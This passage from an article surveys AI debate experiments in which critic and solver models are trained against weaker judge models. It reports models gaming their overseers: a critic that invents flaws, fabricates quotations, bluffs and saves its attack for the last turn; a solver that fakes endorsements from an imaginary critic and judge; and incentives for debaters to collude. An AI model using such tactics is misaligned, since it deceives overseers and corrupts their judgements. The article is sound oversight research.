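| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 81% | 33% |

An objection is usually strong evidence that the solution is wrong, especially on the logic puzzles, where a made-up objection would have to fit all the example grids. A critic can more easily invent a plausible error in code. One critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program by hand, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the faulty trace after the first debater had pointed out the missing step.

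A critic's agreement is weaker evidence. A quarter of the Opus solutions that the critic endorsed were wrong. When critics endorsed a wrong solution, they had nearly always adopted the first debater's approach and checked the solution against that instead of against the problem itself. This is easy to do when the critic reads the solution before reaching its own answer. In a trial with olympiad mathematics, the first debater gave 300 as the answer to a problem about sharing sweets. The critic called the derivation sound, but the official answer was different.

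The critic is also a copy of the first debater, and the judge comes from the same family of models, so all three may overlook the same mistake. A commenter raised this possibility, and the researchers thought it likely. Agreement from a critic built by another company might be more informative, though different companies' models also share many errors.

### Paying both debaters when they agree

All of this evidence comes from critics who had nothing to gain by agreeing. Their instructions said that both debaters could win or lose, but no training rewarded them for winning. Another commenter objected that such a setup is only a grader with some extra help, not adversarial debate. Training would make the critic's verdict a move in the game, and the verdict might no longer reflect the critic's actual assessment.

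In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered making debate feel safer by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They warned that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the reward would have to depend on whether the debaters seem honest, and the two could earn it by telling lies that support each other. Debate relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a shared reward removes that reason.

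In the crash example, this could happen without any secret arrangement. Suppose each debater earns 1 when the judge rules it right and 0 otherwise, and the judge approves 90% of the answers the critic accepts, whether they are true or not. If the critic objects, T beats N 60% of the time, as before.

| First debater's answer | Critic's average reward for agreeing | Critic's average reward for objecting |
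|---|---|---|
| T (true) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| N (near miss) | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The critic always does best to agree, so the first debater earns 0.9 with either answer and has no reason to choose T. The critic would object to N but not to T only if the judge approved undisputed answers between 40% and 60% of the time, and a judge who trusted agreement so little would not gain much from hearing it.

The rule that Elasky and colleagues plan for future training works better here. Under it, debaters gain nothing by agreeing, and both lose points if they agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss or a shared mistake is worth −1, and the judge decides whether an answer is wrong. When the debaters agree, each loses 0.1 on average, because the judge rejects 10% of undisputed answers. The critic gains 0.2 by objecting to N and loses 0.2 by objecting to T, so it objects only to N. The first debater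 then loses 0.1 with T and 0.2 with N, so it tells the truth.

This works as long as the judge approves more than 80% of undisputed answers. If T beat N only 51% of the time, the judge would have to approve more than 98%, since otherwise the critic would do better to object to T as well. If N were the easier answer to defend, both debaters would settle on N. Both would then have a reason to hide its flaw from the judge, because both lose if the judge finds it. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer has no reason to hide the flaw, but, like the bound opponent of 2024, it does have a reason to attack true answers.

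## Reinforcement learning with a critic paid when the answer is rejected

The experiments with bound and free critics involved no training. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in which training through the game shapes the answer itself. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is correct. Bob gives no answer of his own and receives more reward when the judge rejects hers more often.

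### How Alice and Bob learn

Alice and Bob are the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and each has one known answer, which is not used to compute the debaters' rewards. The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

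Alice's reward is the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favor her, and Bob's is the rest. Only her final answer counts, so the judge should side with her if she reached the right number, even by faulty reasoning.

For each problem, the training program picks either Alice's turn or Bob's turn at random. If it picks Bob's, it takes one solution by Alice, samples several criticisms of it from Bob, and makes the more successful ones more likely in future. If it picks Alice's, it samples several solutions, has Bob criticise each one, and makes the solutions that withstand his criticism better more likely. Each player therefore learns against the current version of the other.

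In early trials, Bob's criticisms became very long and he won almost every debate, because the judge was too easily impressed by length. The researchers limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted points for going over. They think that without a limit like this, a critic will usually learn to fool the judge. The drawback is that Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

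### Two points higher, with no decline afterwards

The study compares debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge sees only her solution, without Bob. In the other, a program compares her answer with the known answer, which shows roughly how well she could do with perfect feedback.

| Alice's reward comes from | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
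| The judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing Bob | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the judge's alone. They admit that this probability is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

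Comparing peak accuracy understates the practical difference, because the researchers could find the peaks only by knowing the true answers. A developer who has to rely on a judge doesn't know when accuracy peaks. After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone but stayed close to its highest level with Bob. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into Alice's solutions and partly because the researchers made each learning step four times smaller to keep the game stable.

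One problem shows what Alice learned without Bob. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, which included an imaginary Bob who "can't find flaws" and an imaginary judge who called her logic clean.

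When Alice trained without Bob, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations by 30% of the way through, and later nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop this habit, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

To measure how reliable the judge remained, the study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If the judge accepts *a* correct answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*, the coefficient is

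(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The coefficient fell steadily during training with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer with Bob. A judge can become less reliable by accepting too many answers or by rejecting too many. The next table illustrates both cases with invented numbers for 70 correct and 30 wrong answers.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Matthews coefficient | Advantage of a correct answer |
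|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.52 | 52 points |
| Taken in by Alice | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.25 | 14 points |
| Taken in by Bob | 30 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.36 | 36 points |

The last column is again Youden's J, which determines how much Alice gains by being right. The judge Alice has fooled accepts 93 of her 100 answers, compared with 70 for the careful judge, but gives her much less incentive to find the correct one. A judge Bob has fooled rejects most correct answers but still rewards them much more than wrong ones.

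Training also seems to have stabilized. The researchers had versions of Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the other way round. Bob stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared.

### Why Bob stopped conceding

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, though the study gives no figures. His standard prompt called him an "Honest Broker" with a "primary duty" to the truth, and told him to confirm correct solutions. A second version told him never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if he found no mistake, to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. By late in training, he attacked Alice's solutions with either prompt.

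Bob, the critic, gets a reward of 1 when the judge rejects the solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time when Bob confirms it and 85% of the time when he objects. Bob then earns 0.05 on average by conceding and 0.15 by objecting. Because any objection that sometimes persuades the judge earns more than conceding, training makes concessions less and less common.

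In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, where critics were not rewarded for winning, an objection was usually strong evidence of a mistake. If Bob objects to everything, the fact that he objects is no longer evidence, and only the content of his objections can help the judge. The judge's instructions account for this by stating that Bob has been told to find flaws even in correct solutions.

With the standard judge, Bob relied mainly on two tactics. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified, which often convinced the judge. He also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether the numbers could be complex. This sometimes won him a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

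The first tactic could expose an answer that was close but wrong. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. She worked out a lower bound of about 15.86 and gave it as her answer. Bob, within his 100 words, correctly objected that no three positive numbers reach that bound, and the judge rejected her answer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

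In another debate, Alice correctly found the two values of *x* for which three given terms form a geometric sequence. Bob said she was wrong, claiming that her treatment of a special case contradicted itself. The judge redid the algebra, found no contradiction, and accepted her answer.

This judge could check much of the mathematics itself. To see what happens when it can't, the researchers removed its private reasoning and limited its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Bob then turned to bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Most of his valid objections concerned numbers or symbols that Alice had copied incorrectly.

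Letting Alice reply to Bob helped this weaker judge, although it had made no difference in early trials with the standard judge. The weaker judge focused more on the mathematics and stayed more reliable, and training with it brought Alice to nearly the accuracy she reached with the standard judge and no reply. But Alice, like Bob, resorted to capital letters and accusations of misconduct in her replies.

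### Why the truth still pays

Alice can learn to answer truthfully even if Bob is dishonest, as long as he is more likely to get her answer rejected by pointing out a real mistake than by making one up. If made-up mistakes worked just as well, she would gain nothing by being right.

To test how strong this incentive is, the study told Alice to lie. Her prompt told her to solve the problem privately, hide a subtle mistake in the solution she showed the judge, and make sure her final answer was wrong. At first she mostly obeyed, though not always skilfully. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. Alice tried an approach, found that it gave no solution, and announced 1,024 anyway, which is wrong because its seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. In some other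 debates, she told the judge that she was supposed to give a wrong answer.

Training brought Alice's accuracy back to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt. By then she was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. The recovery did not depend on the debate, since it also happened without Bob. The judge alone rejected enough wrong answers that lying gave Alice no advantage. As in the main experiment, adding Bob made the peak somewhat higher and kept the judge reliable for longer.

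In another version with the weakened judge, the researchers told Bob to mislead as well, by attacking Alice's correct solutions and defending her wrong ones. He invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not stop this. The judge believed many of his claims and became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level as in ordinary debates with that judge. This is the study's clearest evidence that a true answer can be the better opening move against a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues call it a fairly mild test, because training may override an instruction in a prompt more easily than a deceptive habit the model has already learned.

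In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to reward Bob. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, which suggests that his dishonesty was not simply due to a lack of ability. But he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict. So it may be hard to train a critic who is both honest and persuasive, even with an answer key, and the ordinary game gives Bob no incentive to become one.

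### Letting the debaters draw

In preliminary experiments, the study allowed draws, which could spare the critic from having to attack true answers. The results were no better than with the judge alone, and some were worse. The study doesn't report details such as who could propose a draw or what reward each debater received for one.

Draws could do harm. For example, if Bob can concede and each debater then gets half a point, he will concede whenever his objection has less than a 50% chance of success.

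| Chance that a correct answer survives an objection | Chance that a wrong answer survives an objection | Alice's gain from being right, no draws | Alice's gain from being right, with draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the first row, Bob concedes to both answers, so Alice gets 0.5 points whichever she gives. In the second row, he concedes only to the correct answer, which limits her to 0.5 when she could have earned 0.8. Draws make Bob more honest about correct answers in this example, but they also reduce Alice's reward for giving correct answers. Whether this happened in the actual trials is unknown.

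The researchers also tried showing the judge two of Alice's solutions, without any criticism, and rewarding the one it preferred. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it saw one solution at a time. Comparing two answers did not help the judge tell which was correct.

### When the critic takes in the judge

In an earlier 2026 experiment, the critic was much more successful at misleading the judge. The experiment was run by the team whose debaters often gave essentially the same solution when both could answer. Here only one debater answered. The team trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to solve problems from a standard set of competition mathematics and to criticise solutions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

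The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, correct or not. In a version with four turns, it learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the last message of the debate, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the researchers also used Qwen3-30B as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

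The solver's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended up higher than in training without a critic but lower than in training with the true answers. This is possible for the same reason that the judge whom Bob fools in the table still rewards the truth. Elasky and colleagues point out another asymmetry between the two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. But if a judge rejected nearly everything, the solver would have very little to learn from. The reported comparison also uses only one run of each version, so the differences are uncertain.

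The team blamed the critic's incentives and its having the last word. The last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in the main version of the DeepMind study, where the judge stayed reliable. Bob's word limit and the more capable judge may account for much of the difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest the results also differed because their own model still had more mathematics to learn, whereas Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems, which probably led the other team to restrict its reasoning artificially.

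### Does Bob need to learn at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, tested the value of a skilled critic without changing any model's weights. It used best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each. A weaker model judged each solution-criticism pair, and the researchers then calculated what would happen if both debaters chose their best moves.

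Bob's best criticism of a solution is the one that makes the judge least confident in it, and Alice's best solution is the one that keeps the judge most confident after Bob's criticism. The researchers could make one debater more skilful without changing the other by varying how many outputs each could choose from. Their prompts forbade Bob to concede.

The main experiments covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proof. Without a critic, picking the programs the judge liked best reduced accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect and also helped with the proofs. Bob's choice of criticism, whether one at random or the most damaging of ten, made hardly any difference. Adding a reply by Alice improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

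A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's verdicts over many ordinary criticisms helped a lot, but selecting the harshest criticism added little. Much of Bob's value may therefore come from giving the judge several chances to look at a solution, rather than from trying to defeat Alice.

One published example shows that a criticism's success may have little to do with its accuracy. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For the smallest network with two branches, in which two points are each connected to a central starting point, the formula gives 6. In a weak criticism, the critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong criticism, the critic claimed that the true number was 4, and the judge's confidence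 fell to zero.

The answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the outer points and the second returns to the centre. From there it takes an average of three more moves to reach the other outer point, because half the time the walk goes back to the one it has already visited. The strong criticism was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. Rejecting the program was correct, so this mistake would have given Alice a useful training signal.

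The finding that an unskilled critic is enough seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where preliminary trials with critics that did not learn did no better than the judge alone. Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that choosing the best of ten or twenty outputs applies much weaker pressure than training, and cannot show whether a trick learned on one problem spreads to others. Over thousands of problems, Alice might learn what a fixed Bob always overlooks, and only a Bob who keeps learning could catch up. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Arcadia Alignment's critics could not reason privately to check an objection before making it.

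### Beyond mathematics

A program can check the answers to competition problems, so a model can be trained on them without debate. Kenton and colleagues chose these problems because they wanted to see when a judge is being fooled. They are more interested in qualities that are harder to measure, such as whether other programmers can maintain a coding agent's code, not just whether it passes the tests.

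The judge in the study was also not much weaker than Alice. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about three quarters. People who oversee a much more capable system might be more like the weakened judge, with whom Bob mostly bluffed. Calculation also can't expose a bluff in matters of taste or value, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones.

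They also found that when they trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, what she learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what she learned about mathematics. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem requires different mathematics. If so, training on a few tasks that the judge assesses badly could teach a model bad habits that spread to its answers on many others.

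Using mathematics problems may have made the judge's task harder than necessary. Only the final answer counted, so a flaw in Alice's reasoning was not enough to reject her solution, and the judge might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. If the task were to write a valid proof, one confirmed flaw would decide the outcome, as it does in the theoretical debates about a single claim.

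Open-ended work has the opposite difficulty, because almost any essay or computer program, even a good one, has real flaws that Bob could point out. A judge who only accepts or rejects would have to decide how serious each flaw is. If the judge gave too much weight to minor flaws, Alice would again do best with the answer Bob could criticise least.
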